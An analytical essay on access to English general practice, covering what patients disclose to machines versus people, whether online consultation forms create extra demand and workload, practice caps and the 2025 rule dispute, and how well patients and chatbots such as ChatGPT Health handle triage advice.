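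Yokotani, Takagi and Wakashima (2018), in *Advantages of Virtual Agents over Clinical Psychologists during Comprehensive Mental Health Interviews*, had 55 Japanese students interviewed by both a virtual agent and a psychologist, in random order. The students disclosed more symptoms overall to the psychologist, but more sex-related symptoms to the virtual agent. The psychologist's interviews were longer and covered past as well as current symptoms, which could explain the higher total. The psychologist was a man and 30 of the students were women, so some of the women may have withheld sex-related symptoms from him in particular rather than from people in general.

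Other comparisons have found no difference or the opposite result. *Audio, video, chat, email, or survey* found no systematic differences in disclosure between those five interview methods. In an experiment with only 22 participants, people disclosed more to a chatbot that the researchers introduced as human, according to PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*.

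The subject of the conversation might explain much of this disagreement. People hold back from a human when they fear judgement, and from a machine when they doubt that it will understand or use what they say. Someone with flu has little to be ashamed of, so they gain no relief from talking to a machine and still have those doubts. Someone with a sexual problem may be relieved enough to confide in the machine despite them. Some health survey research fits this explanation. *Mode Effects on Self-Reported Health Across Web-Based, Interviewer-Administered, and Nurse-Administered Modes* cites studies in which people reported fewer psychiatric symptoms to doctors and nurses than on forms they completed alone, and others in which people reported more intense pain to nurses.

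If this is right, the same patient might tell an automated tool more about her low mood than she would tell a person, but less about her chest pain. But the experiments also differ in other ways. Reis and colleagues asked for written reports, while the virtual interviewers held spoken conversations designed to build rapport. A better test would vary both the topic and whether a person or a machine receives the account within one experiment.

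### What patients say about writing to their practice

PATCHS is an online consultation tool in which patients answer a fixed set of questions in their own words. *Patient experiences of an online consultation system* (Moschogianis, Darley and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 25 patients who had used it and more than 21,000 written comments from 11,851 patients at 240 practices. The questions appear in a "chatbot", but practice staff deal with the requests, so the study is mainly evidence about describing a problem in writing rather than about confiding in a machine.

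Patients disagreed about whether sensitive subjects were easier to raise in writing or in person. A 40-year-old woman thought it would be hard to explain a mental health problem "in those boxes", and said that talking face to face often brings out other aspects. A 35-year-old man thought that someone who was embarrassed might explain the problem better in writing. A 73-year-old man who tended to put off seeing a doctor found that writing made his worry feel slightly more distant. Patients with hearing loss, anxiety or autism usually found the tool easier than talking, while some with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder found it harder.

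Writing also led some patients to give more detail. One man said that in person he would probably just "stick your foot out and say, have a look". On the form he had to describe the problem, and he could reread and expand his description before sending it. That description may be more complete than what he would have said aloud, though a doctor who can see the foot needs less description.

A 45-year-old woman, by contrast, had twice filled in the form only to find that the GP hadn't read it before the consultation, which put her off including any detail. Her future requests may therefore be incomplete, and better questions would do little to change that. The researchers advise practices to read the request first and not ask patients to repeat it.

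Only 11% of the patients the researchers approached agreed to an interview, and the study didn't include people who avoided the tool altogether. One of the researchers owns shares in the company that develops PATCHS. The interviews can still show why individual patients write more or less, but not how complete the requests were.

### Free text, fixed questions and follow-up questions

A free-text box misses whatever the patient doesn't think to mention. If a patient writes in about a headache and doesn't mention a stiff neck, the doctor can't tell whether her neck is fine or whether she didn't realise it mattered. A structured form can ask about the stiff neck directly and get a yes or no. The answers may also depend less on who the patient thinks is reading, since ticking a box takes the same effort either way.

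A structured form misses whatever its designers didn't ask about. Suppose a woman ticks "headache", "moderate" and "no fever", but the form has nowhere to add that her whole family has had headaches since they turned the heating on. The cause could be carbon monoxide from a faulty boiler. She might well have mentioned the heating in a free-text box, even without knowing why it mattered.

PATCHS patients who had used multiple-choice forms described them as restrictive, complicated and time-consuming. Moschogianis and colleagues recommend letting patients write freely. This is good evidence of what these patients preferred, but a form that patients like can still miss important symptoms. A sensible compromise would be to let patients describe the problem in their own words and then ask a few specific questions about what they left out.

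A large randomised study supports asking more questions. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Fitbit app to assign 13,917 people to one of five versions of a chatbot Google built for the study. One version let the user lead the conversation, much as an ordinary chatbot does. Two asked the standard questions doctors learn to ask, such as when the symptom began and what makes it worse, and two chose their own questions. All five gave a list of possible diagnoses.

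The researchers counted a list as accurate if its top five entries included the diagnosis that the participant reported receiving from a healthcare provider. Accuracy was on average about 28% higher in the four versions that asked for more information than in the one that let users lead. The versions with standard questions reached 77.5% and those that chose their own questions reached 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Asking questions seems to have mattered more than how they were chosen, which is encouraging for practices with simple forms.

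Only 1,228 of the roughly 40,000 people who enrolled reported a diagnosis that the researchers could use as a check, which weakens the result. Most enrollees never completed a conversation. If impatient users were more likely to abandon the longer interviews, those who finished them may have been people who give fuller answers anyway.

Breda and colleagues also measured diagnoses, not missing information or urgency. A chatbot can reach the right diagnosis without learning everything that matters for triage, and a wrong diagnosis doesn't always lead it to misjudge urgency. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the study can't show whether follow-up questions recover what people would have told a doctor.

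In a smaller study at one hospital, a Google chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients while physicians watched, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The physicians never had to stop a conversation on the safety grounds set in advance, but they did step in to correct or supplement up to six of them. Without a comparison group, the study also can't show how much more the patients would have told a person.

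The University of Würzburg's account of the Reis experiment recommends showing patients examples of good descriptions and having the AI ask for missing details. Researchers could test the second idea by repeating the experiment with follow-up questions for half of each group. If the questions narrowed the gap between the chatbot and physician groups, they would be recovering some of what people leave out for a machine. If the researchers already knew the patients' histories, they could also check whether the extra words contained the facts that mattered.

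## Whether easier access creates more demand

Whether doctors have time to follow up a vague online request depends partly on how many requests arrive. Many GPs suspect that online forms bring in more, since sending one takes a few minutes and patients don't have to wait on hold. Supporters of the forms reply that patients are mostly typing what they would otherwise have said by telephone. Each view fits some patients, because a form can add to a practice's request count in several different ways.

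### Four kinds of request

Four hypothetical patients use a practice's new form on its first day. A man with gout fills it in instead of telephoning, so his contact has moved from one route to another. A woman writes about a rash, hears nothing by noon and also telephones, so her call is a duplicate. A lorry driver who gave up on the telephone queue two months ago reports blood in his urine. A student with a two-day-old cold asks about antibiotics. Without the form, she would have stayed in bed and recovered.

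Of the four patients, only the lorry driver and the student have created induced demand. GPs who complain of overuse may have all four in mind, but the word only really suits the student. The lorry driver has blood in the urine, which can be a sign of cancer, so that request may be the most valuable one of the day. *The Impact of Digital-First Consultations on Workload in General Practice* (Salisbury, Murphy and Duncan, 2020) uses "supply-related demand" instead of the usual "supply-induced demand", because the extra requests may reflect existing need that became visible only when access improved.

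Some requests are harder to classify as new demand. A request from a patient who would otherwise have gone to A&E adds to demand on the practice but not on the NHS as a whole. GPs told HSSIB that some tools deal with only one problem at a time. A patient who used to save up three problems for one appointment may therefore send three forms, which the practice counts as three requests instead of one, although the patient is no more ill than before.

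Whether a request needed care is also partly a matter of opinion. A feverish baby may need a doctor's attention even if the fever turns out to be harmless. A 2015 report estimated that 27% of GP appointments were "potentially avoidable", but that figure came from 56 GPs judging 5,128 of their own appointments, as the blogger amcunningham72 points out in *Digital Triage in General Practice*.

One GP partner was blunter, telling Atherton, Eccles and colleagues (2025), in *Access to general practice appointments and sustainable change*, that she often wondered how a patient had managed to get an appointment but hardly ever wondered why one had waited two weeks. However, she saw only the patients who got through, so her impression left out those who gave up.

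### What a request count leaves out

Salisbury and colleagues estimate how much online demand is new by calculating the change in total contacts from a month before the form arrived to a month after. They subtract the face-to-face appointments that resulted directly from an online contact, then divide the remainder by the number of online contacts.

Suppose a practice had 1,000 contacts a month before it introduced the online form and 1,200 afterwards, 400 of them online. If 150 of the 1,200 were appointments that followed from a form, there were only 50 additional requests, equal to 12.5% of the online requests. A manager who looked only at the totals would see a rise of 200 and might attribute four times as many new requests to the form as it had produced.

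The formula works only with good records, because staff have to know which appointments came from which forms. It would still count the woman who rang about her rash as new demand, since her call wasn't a face-to-face appointment. It also assumes that nothing else changed between the two months, so a flu outbreak would look like demand created by the form. The formula also doesn't distinguish the lorry driver from the student, so somebody would have to read the requests and find out what the patients would otherwise have done.

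In late 2025 the BMA, the doctors' union, said that a "near-record 40 million" patients had used GP services in October, the first month of new rules on online access, and that it had warned this would happen. A single month's total can't show why patients came, and "near-record" implies that an earlier month, before the rules, was busier.

### Whether online triage saves work

Easier access would save work, the argument goes, because a GP can read and answer a written request faster than she can see a patient, and for many requests a written answer is enough. The remaining patients would go straight to the right person, who may be a pharmacist or a nurse. The argument also depends on patients asking for help about as often as they did before.

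The time a practice saves by moving contacts online depends on how long each form takes and how many patients still need an appointment. In an invented example, a practice handles 100 contacts at 10 minutes each, which takes 1,000 minutes. Forty of them move online, where each takes 4 minutes, but half of those patients still need a 10-minute appointment. The practice now spends 600 minutes on the 60 contacts that didn't move, 160 minutes on the forms and 200 minutes on the 20 follow-up appointments. The total is 960 minutes, a saving of 40 minutes.

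Each online request costs 9 minutes on average (4 for the form, plus half of 10). About 4.4 extra online requests therefore cancel the whole saving. More generally, if an ordinary contact takes *T* minutes, a form takes *t* minutes and a share *c* of online requests end online, the practice breaks even when new requests make up a share *c* − *t*/*T* of everything that arrives online. Here that is 0.5 − 0.4, or 10%. The share that end online matters a great deal:

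| Online requests that end online | Minutes per online request | Total minutes with no new requests | Extra online requests that cancel the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 11 | 1,040 | None needed: the practice already loses 40 minutes |
| 50% | 9 | 960 | 4.4 |
| 70% | 7 | 880 | 17.1 |

The kind of new request matters too. If the student's cold needs only a written reply, it takes 4 minutes, and ten requests like it would use up the practice's 40-minute saving. The lorry driver needs the form read and an appointment, which takes 14 minutes, so three patients like him would more than use up the saving. The requests that GPs resent most may be quicker to deal with than the ones that justify the form.

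It is plausible that forms are quick to deal with, but this has not been well measured. Salisbury and colleagues use their own estimate of 4 minutes, with a range of 3 to 5. GPs told HSSIB that they experienced "decision fatigue" after working through many online requests, and that the mental load made them more likely to miss something. Four minutes of reading may therefore tire a doctor more than four minutes of a routine appointment.

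Sources disagree more about how many requests end online. In two British studies that Salisbury and colleagues reviewed, about 30% did, whereas one supplier claimed 70%. Practices may get better results when patients choose to write than when everyone has to. But some of the patients whose requests end online might never have contacted the practice otherwise. If a form attracted hundreds of these patients with colds, a larger share of requests would end online, but the practice would be busier than before.

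Sending patients to other staff could save GPs time. The researchers left this out of their model because they found too little evidence on how often it happens, compared with the redirection receptionists already do, or on how many of these patients later come back to the GP. Redirecting patients also moves work to a nurse or pharmacist, which isn't necessarily more efficient for the health service as a whole.

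### The 2020 model

Salisbury and colleagues searched for studies published up to September 2019 and entered figures from 29 papers into a spreadsheet. In their main scenario for online forms, 90% of requests go online and GP workload rises by 25%. Workload rises by 3% for practices that start with a telephone call and by 31% for video.

The 25% comes from the 4 minutes a GP spends on each form and the conversation that 70% of the patients then need. Of these patients, 46% get a 5-minute telephone call and 54% a 9-minute face-to-face appointment. If 48% of calls also lead to an appointment, as in the model's telephone scenario, a call takes an average of 5 + 0.48 × 9, or 9.3, minutes including any follow-up appointment. An online request then takes about 10.4 minutes of GP time, compared with about 9.0 for a conventional one.

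This double handling would raise the workload by about 13.5% even if no patient made an extra request. The researchers also assume that 10% of online requests are new, which brings the rise to 25%. So more than half of the predicted increase is not induced demand. To reduce double handling, a practice could start by using the form to identify patients who obviously need to come in, and not telephoning them first.

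In this model, online forms save GP time only if about half of requests end online and fewer than 4% are new. The limit on new requests is stricter than the 10% in the invented example, partly because a real face-to-face appointment takes 9 minutes rather than 10, so avoiding one saves less time.

The model's 10% figure is the researchers' own estimate, and they considered anything from a 10% fall to a 30% rise plausible. They didn't grade the quality of the studies they used. British patients rarely used online forms at the time, so the scenario in which 90% of requests go online was a projection. The model also covers only GPs' time, although receptionists and nurses now do much of the sorting. The studies of digital consultations in other countries gave conflicting results, with five reporting more consultations or higher costs and three reporting reductions.

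### What happened when practices changed

The older evidence on telephone triage comes from a stronger design. ESTEEM, a randomised trial published in the *Lancet* in 2014, tested it on patients who wanted a same-day appointment. According to amcunningham72, total contacts rose by 33%, costs were similar, and triage appeared safe but did not reduce clinicians' contact time. The 33% does not measure induced demand, because a call followed by an appointment counts as two contacts for one problem, so the total would rise even if the same patients rang about the same things.

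*Evaluation of telephone first approach to demand management in English general practice* (Newbould, Abel and colleagues, 2017) studied practices where every patient who wanted a GP had to speak to one by telephone first. In the 59 practices with workload data, consultations rose by 28%, but the time GPs spent consulting rose by only 8%, with an uncertainty range from a 1% fall to a 17% rise. Measuring workload by the number of consultations would have overestimated the increase.

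Practices varied widely around these averages. Some doubled their consultations, while others cut their workload. These workload figures had no control group and came from one of the two companies that sold the system, though the researchers did the analysis. The researchers also compared the practices' hospital use with that of other practices. A&E attendance did not drop at first, as it should have if easier access had simply drawn people away from A&E, although its growth slowed by about 2% a year. Hospital admissions rose by 2%.

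*How is primary care access changing?* (Chappell, Dias and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence against induced demand from online forms. It covers 10.4 million requests to 154 English practices between March 2019 and February 2022. All the practices used askmyGP, a short free-text form, and staff filled it in for patients who telephoned or walked in. The researchers could therefore count requests by every route, which most studies can't do.

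Patients made an average of 3.8 requests each in the year before the pandemic, 3.7 in its first year and 4.0 in its second. Before the pandemic, the online share grew without a matching rise in total requests. During the pandemic, online requests did not increase relative to calls, although an increase would be expected if the form were generating extra demand. Over the whole period, requests rose by 15.4% among patients over 74, who were the least likely to use the form. Chappell and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence of supply-induced demand.

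This is good evidence that the form did not cause a surge in demand. It is weaker evidence that the form created no demand, because the practices were already using it when the data began and there was no comparison group. The sample also changed, growing from 33 practices in the first year to 140 in the second. Covid-19 kept many people away, and the annual rate fell to 2.1 requests per patient in April 2020. This could have hidden an increase caused by the form.

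The rise from 3.8 to 4.0 requests, about 5%, could easily be chance. But in the hypothetical practice above, 4.4 extra requests per 100 contacts were enough to cancel the saving, so a rate that looks steady on a graph could still leave doctors with no time saved. Several of the researchers worked for or received money from NHS England, which promotes this way of working.

More recent figures suggest that easier access does increase demand. The blogger amcunningham72 used public NHS data for February 2026 to compare practices by how many online requests they received. Among about 4,300 practices with telephone data, those with the heaviest online use had a combined 25.5 answered calls and online requests per 1,000 patients per working day, compared with 20.7 at those with the lightest. The blogger interprets the difference as extra demand rather than patients switching between phone and online.

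That conclusion goes further than the data. The total leaves out unanswered calls, and in practices with little online use, staff answered only 52% of calls between 8am and 10am. When a patient who used to hang up sends a form instead, the total rises without any increase in demand. A patient who sends a form and then rings counts twice. Practices may also have promoted their forms because they were already busy. The comparison does show that staff at these practices handle more contacts, but appointment counts may understate the doctors' share of that work. Doctors provided only about 25 appointments per 1,000 patients a day, compared with 23, and appointment records often miss the time spent reading and answering forms.

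### Whose requests the forms bring in

There are some signs that online forms help patients whom the telephone queue had shut out, which one would not expect if the forms mostly attracted trivial requests. In the most deprived fifth of areas, amcunningham72 found that practices with heavy online use detected 50.4% of cancers through urgent referral, against 48.5% at practices with light use. There was no significant difference in other areas. Someone who can't wait on hold during a shift may be able to fill in a form during a break. But the practices with heavy online use may also have been better run in other ways, as the blogger acknowledges, so the forms may not explain the difference.

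The same practices may have had less time for routine care. Across England, 46.2% of diabetes patients met their treatment targets at practices with light online use, compared with 45.1% at practices with heavy use. The difference is small and has many possible causes, but it is consistent with urgent requests crowding out regular reviews.

The type of form also seems to matter. The contrast Ge and Clarke found between long and short forms extended beyond patients' overall experience. At practices that used the longer form heavily, patients also had about 24% lower odds of reporting a good experience of making an appointment and 19% lower odds of seeing their preferred GP. Differences in experience between social groups were generally smaller at practices that used either form heavily. For example, the gap in overall experience between the practices with the most and fewest white patients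 was 6.4 percentage points smaller with the short form and 2.7 points smaller with the longer one.

Chappell and colleagues studied practices that used a short form and handled every request through a single process. Request rates at those practices were steady, but they may not be at a practice with a long questionnaire, where frustrated patients might abandon the form and telephone instead, or submit the form and telephone as well.

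### Caps, closures and racing

Practices can't always predict how much work a form will bring. One practice HSSIB visited had tried to estimate the workload before introducing its tool, but underestimated need in what staff called a "deprived" area. Several practices responded to high volumes by opening the form for only part of the day or capping the number of requests. They said this was for safety, because the risk in a request is unknown until someone reads it.

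HSSIB heard that practices could reach their cap on requests within minutes of opening, and that patients who then joined the telephone queue found no appointments left. Patients felt they were "racing" one another, and staff called it "fastest finger first". Patients who know the form may close have a reason to send a request at 8am, even for a problem they might otherwise have watched until the afternoon. The early rush fills the cap sooner, which gives more people a reason to hurry the next day. A cap can therefore create some of the demand that staff introduced it to control.

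Limited access can hide demand. HSSIB's investigators watched a father arrive at a practice at 9.30am after coming home from night work to find his son unwell. He had been unable to get through by telephone, and the online form had already closed. The receptionist directed him to the form and, when he explained that he had tried it, told him there were no appointments and he would have to call 111. He had tried to get help by telephone, online and in person, but a count of online requests or appointments would not have included him.

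Atherton and colleagues watched similar adjustments over longer periods. Between November 2022 and February 2024, they spent four to eight weeks in each of eight English practices and interviewed 74 patients and 70 staff. Practices had switched off online tools outside office hours, although the tools were originally meant to let patients leave a message at any time. One practice manager said that round-the-clock opening had been "just unmanageable". Her practice now opened the form only from 8.15am to 6.30pm on weekdays.

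The researchers call this constant adjustment "persistent tinkering" and consider it a reasonable response to the pressure, but it had side effects. Some practices stopped patients booking far ahead because too many failed to turn up. A patient who would happily wait ten days for a routine appointment then had to ask for an urgent one or try again later. This increased demand for urgent appointments, and some patients described exaggerating their symptoms to get one.

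Practices also created duplicate contacts themselves. A researcher heard a receptionist offer a patient a call back from an urgent care doctor, then suggest the online form, and then, on learning that she had no computer, tell her to ring again the following week. At another practice, a GP said each doctor was limited to 25 patient contacts a day, which covered only about 15 patients because many needed a telephone call and then an appointment. The practice reduced this duplication by letting patients choose between a call and a visit at the start.

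### After October 2025

The rule that took effect on 1 October 2025 stopped practices from closing the form during the working day. Two days earlier, the BMA warned in *GPs in England give Health Secretary 48 hours to avoid dispute* (2025) that patients would be able to send unlimited requests from 8am to 6.30pm on weekdays, with no extra staff to handle them. The union entered a formal dispute on the day the rule began. In *GPs enter dispute with Government over unsafe online access rules* (2025), the chair of its GP committee said the government had promised safeguards and not delivered them.

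The union's safety concern is that staff could miss an urgent request among hundreds of routine ones. GPs had made the same point before the rule existed. Practice staff in *Challenges to quality in contemporary, hybrid general practice* argued that unchecked demand would quickly overwhelm their systems, and that urgent problems and vulnerable patients would be overlooked among the many requests.

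The BMA surveyed 1,300 practices. According to The Independent, 74% reported more work, 45% had moved staff to cope with the changes and 42% said they were having to cut face-to-face appointments. Wes Streeting, then health secretary, replied that the union had agreed to the changes and that the vast majority of practices had adopted them. The survey is useful evidence of how practices felt, but the union was in a dispute and was surveying its own side, and practices under strain had more reason to respond.

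Some practices may have replaced caps with redirection. Pulse reported that BMA advice covered sending patients to urgent care centres, walk-in centres and pharmacies once a practice reached capacity. NHS England wrote to all GPs urging them to ignore "irresponsible" advice from one local committee of GPs. When a practice redirects a patient who still needs care, its workload falls but another service has to see the patient.

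The February 2026 figures suggest that patients were still hurrying, although keeping the form open all day should have made racing pointless if caps had caused it. amcunningham72 found that 42% of online requests at practices with heavy online use arrived between 8am and 10am. The telephone rush was smaller at these practices, with 25% of the day's calls arriving in those two hours, against 35% at practices with light online use. But answered calls and online requests together came to 8.4 per 1,000 patients in the same two hours, against 6.0 at light-use practices, so staff had 40% more calls and requests to handle.

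One explanation is that a telephone line can take only so many callers at once, while any number of people can send a form at 8am. Habit may also contribute, and so may closing the form overnight, which the rule still allows. Or patients may have correctly worked out that appointments run out while the form is still open, in which case longer opening hours give them no reason to wait.

Neither the union's survey nor the February data compares the same practices before and after the rule, so the rule's effect on demand remains uncertain. They can't settle the question of safety either, because that would require knowing how long urgent requests waited before anyone read them and whether the wait grew after October 2025.

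The dispute is now also about money. Pye (2026), in *Extra £50 per patient would 'regain' ground lost to inflation*, dates the dispute from the contract that the government imposed in April 2026, and reports that practices stopped sharing some patient data a month later. The contract also requires same-day access for 90% of patients whose needs staff judge to be urgent, according to *Thinking Differently About Same Day Access*. This could help seriously ill patients, but it also gives other patients another reason to describe their needs as urgent.

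In December 2026 the BMA said that GPs would escalate their action by 7 January unless the government committed to more funding. *GPs to escalate fight against Labour cuts* (Workers Revolutionary Party, 2026), a party newspaper report, describes new union guidance that each practice should cap online requests at a level it considers safe, measured by the workload they create and not by how many arrive. This is more sensible than a simple cap, which counts a request that takes 4 minutes to answer the same as one that takes 14. It is also harder to apply, because somebody has to read each request to know how much work it will take.

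## Whether patients follow the advice they get

Sometimes a patient gets no appointment, only a recommendation, such as to rest at home, see a GP this week or go to A&E tonight, and has to decide whether to follow it. Adherence means that the patient's action matches the recommendation, whether or not the advice was good.

Suppose a man's calf starts to ache two days after a long flight. He tells a chatbot about the ache but not the flight, and it suggests that he has strained a muscle and should rest for a few days. He follows the advice and stays at home, but he actually has a blood clot. This is over-reliance, because he accepted advice that was wrong. He wasn't necessarily careless, since the explanation was plausible and he didn't know that the flight mattered. If he had already decided to rest the leg and ignored the reply, he would have adhered to the advice without relying on it,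 but his medical record would look the same.

Justified disregard means rejecting advice for a good reason, usually because the patient knows something relevant that the tool did not take into account. For example, suppose a woman notices that her urine is red, and an online symptom checker tells her to go to A&E for possible bleeding. The tool didn't ask about food, but she ate beetroot the night before, and it has turned her urine red in the past. She waits, and the colour is gone by morning.

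A good outcome isn't enough to justify ignoring a warning. Under the cautious ambulance rule in the first section's example, only 1 caller in 100 at the threshold had an emergency. If all 100 ignored the warning, 99 would come to no harm and might feel they had been right. But they were lucky, because they knew nothing that set them apart from the one who needed the ambulance. That caller would have under-relied on the tool by rejecting correct advice.

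### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about a medical problem. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK through an online platform between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o (340 people), Llama 3 (343) or Command R+ (314). The control group (301) used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the NHS website.

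Each participant worked through up to two of ten written scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions that influenced their choice. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group.

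They also gave the models the full text of each scenario, with no participant involved. The models nearly always named a relevant condition but were much worse at choosing the level of care.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one while talking to a participant | Chose the right level of care when given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
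| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of responses and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did about as well as the control group at choosing the level of care, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

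For triage, the level of care matters more than the name of the disease, and the models by themselves chose the right level only 56.3% of the time on average. Participants who always got the model's best answer and followed it would still have chosen wrongly more than four times in ten. The gap between the models' 94.9% average for naming a condition and the participants' 34.5% therefore overstates how much of the problem lay with the participants.

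The participants were also paid £2.25 to imagine that they were ill. Someone with a real headache might read the reply more carefully, or might panic and go to A&E whatever the chatbot recommended. The control group could consult the NHS website, which is a good source, so the finding that these chatbots were no better than what people already had doesn't mean they were useless.

### What went missing in the conversations

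Participants often left out symptoms, even though a written scenario had supplied all of them. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and only seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came. In the Würzburg experiment, people wrote shorter reports for a chatbot than for a doctor, but participants in Bean and colleagues' study may not have known which details mattered.

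Two participants given a scenario of subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and the reply correctly recommended emergency care. The other did not mention this, and the reply suggested lying down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency in the model, since the messages were so similar. The sudden onset was an important detail, but the other symptoms were alarming enough that a doctor would have asked how the headache began.

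Asking questions is a large part of what doctors do. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. A chatbot that answers the first message without asking anything loses most of the benefit of taking a history.

Participants lost at least as much information after the chatbot replied, often leaving a relevant condition it had mentioned out of their final answer. On average, the three chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, roughly twice the share of final answers that included one.

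This was probably because participants struggled to tell good suggestions from bad ones, rather than because they were stubborn. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. Some looked for clues in the chatbot's manner, and one explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another deliberately held back information to use as a check on the chatbot's suggestions, which is a clever test but a risky one for somebody who is really ill.

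Some of the replies were themselves confusing. One chatbot focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the problem. In another conversation, a chatbot gave part of an American telephone number and also recommended calling "Triple Zero", the Australian emergency number.

Testing without people would not have revealed most of this. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, the simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their scores also only weakly predicted which scenarios real participants would find hard.

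All three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expected newer ones to score higher on medical tests but thought it unclear whether users would benefit. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested chatbots on their own, all but one of them released between March 2025 and March 2026. They under-triaged 5.5% of psychiatric emergencies in one version of the analysis and 6.7% in the other. But each case was a single written message, so the test left out the steps where Oxford's participants went wrong. Newer chatbots may do better if they ask more questions, but they may still list the right answer among several wrong ones.

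### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026, and researchers began testing it two days later. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the tool under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies. The study did not measure whether patients follow the tool's advice, because the researchers entered the cases themselves and no patient read the replies.

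The main test used 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with measurements such as blood results and one with only symptoms and medical history. The researchers entered each version 16 times, varying details such as the patient's race, sex and obstacles to getting care. The tool had to choose one of four letters, from A for staying at home to D for going to the emergency department immediately.

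The 51.6% comes from 33 misses in 64 responses to just two scenarios. A worsening asthma attack accounted for 28 of the misses, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, accounted for the other five. In four unmistakable emergencies (stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery), the tool chose D in all 128 responses. Across all six emergencies it missed about one in six, and a different choice of scenarios would have produced a different figure. Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that the chatbot failed to send users to the emergency room in 52% of cases that clinicians thought needed it, but that figure leaves out the four emergencies the tool always got right.

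The tool was also often too cautious. When staying at home was the right answer, it recommended seeing a doctor or going to hospital in 64.8% of responses. The figure was 95.3% when the tool had no measurements such as blood results, which a person at home with a sore throat rarely has. It could therefore keep someone with asthma away from hospital and send a healthy person to the doctor, so neither always trusting it nor always ignoring it would be a good rule.

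Healthcare Brew reported that OpenAI had described ChatGPT Health as not "intended for diagnosis or treatment". That disclaimer is a weak defence of bad triage advice, because people will ask the tool whether they need a doctor whatever its stated purpose.

A better objection concerns the format of the test. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested six other models on the original written cases, without the variations in details such as race and sex. They did not have access to ChatGPT Health. On the asthma and ketoacidosis cases, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original instructions, which demanded a one-letter answer and discouraged questions. When the researchers reworded the cases as a patient might and let the models answer in prose, the figure rose to 50%. With the same patient-style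 wording but a one-letter answer, it was 21%.

All the prose answers that counted as under-triage were scored C, meaning "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours", but many of them recommended being seen the same day and going to hospital under certain conditions. For ketoacidosis, a typical reply told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, and to go to the emergency department if the levels were high or couldn't be checked. A score of C makes this advice look much less urgent than it is.

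The right label for the asthma case is also open to dispute. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite guidelines under which the measurements in one version indicate approaching respiratory failure. The doctor who checked answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think the case clearly required an emergency department, because the patient could still speak in full sentences. This was the view of only one doctor, who was also one of the researchers.

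The retest makes 51.6% a poor estimate of how often such tools miss emergencies, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. ChatGPT Health had missed one of the four matching cases, an asthma case. About 60% of the prose answers made the urgency depend on something the patient had to check or report, which creates another risk. A patient who reads "get seen today" and skips the sentence about ketones could wait hours for a GP when they need a hospital. A test with real patients would have to measure whether they read to the end, did the check and acted on the result.

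### What callers to NHS 111 did

NHS 111's records cover real illnesses and real decisions. *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* (Lewis, Stone and colleagues, 2021) linked 3.6 million calls about adults in Yorkshire and the Humber, made between 2013 and 2017, to A&E visits in the next 48 hours. *To what extent do callers follow the advice given* (Nakubulwa, Greenfield and colleagues, 2022) tracked callers of all ages in London over almost the same period and checked whether the first service they used afterwards was the one NHS 111 had recommended.

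| Advice from NHS 111 | Yorkshire and the Humber: went to A&E within 48 hours | London: next recorded contact matched the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance sent | 69.7% | 67% |
| Go to A&E | 68.6% | 43% |
| See a GP or use other community services | 8.5% | 35% |
| Look after yourself at home | 18.2% | 81% |

In Yorkshire, about 31% of people told to go to A&E did not go. Of those told to look after themselves or see a GP or similar service, 10.5% went to A&E anyway, which came to almost 290,000 visits.

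Many of these 290,000 visits look justified. Hospitals admitted 36.7% of the patients, and only 11.7% turned out not to need A&E's facilities. Hospitals admitted just 15.8% of the people who went to A&E on NHS 111's advice. One possible reason for the difference is that NHS 111 sends an ambulance to many of the sickest callers, which leaves people with problems such as minor injuries to make their own way to A&E. The callers who ignored reassuring advice were also self-selected, and probably included many who felt worst.

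An admission doesn't prove that the advice was wrong when the caller received it. Some patients will have got worse, and NHS 111 may have told them to go to A&E if that happened. Others may have seen a GP who sent them on to hospital. In both cases the patient followed the advice but counts in the data as having ignored it. Lewis and colleagues could not separate these groups because they could not see GP visits.

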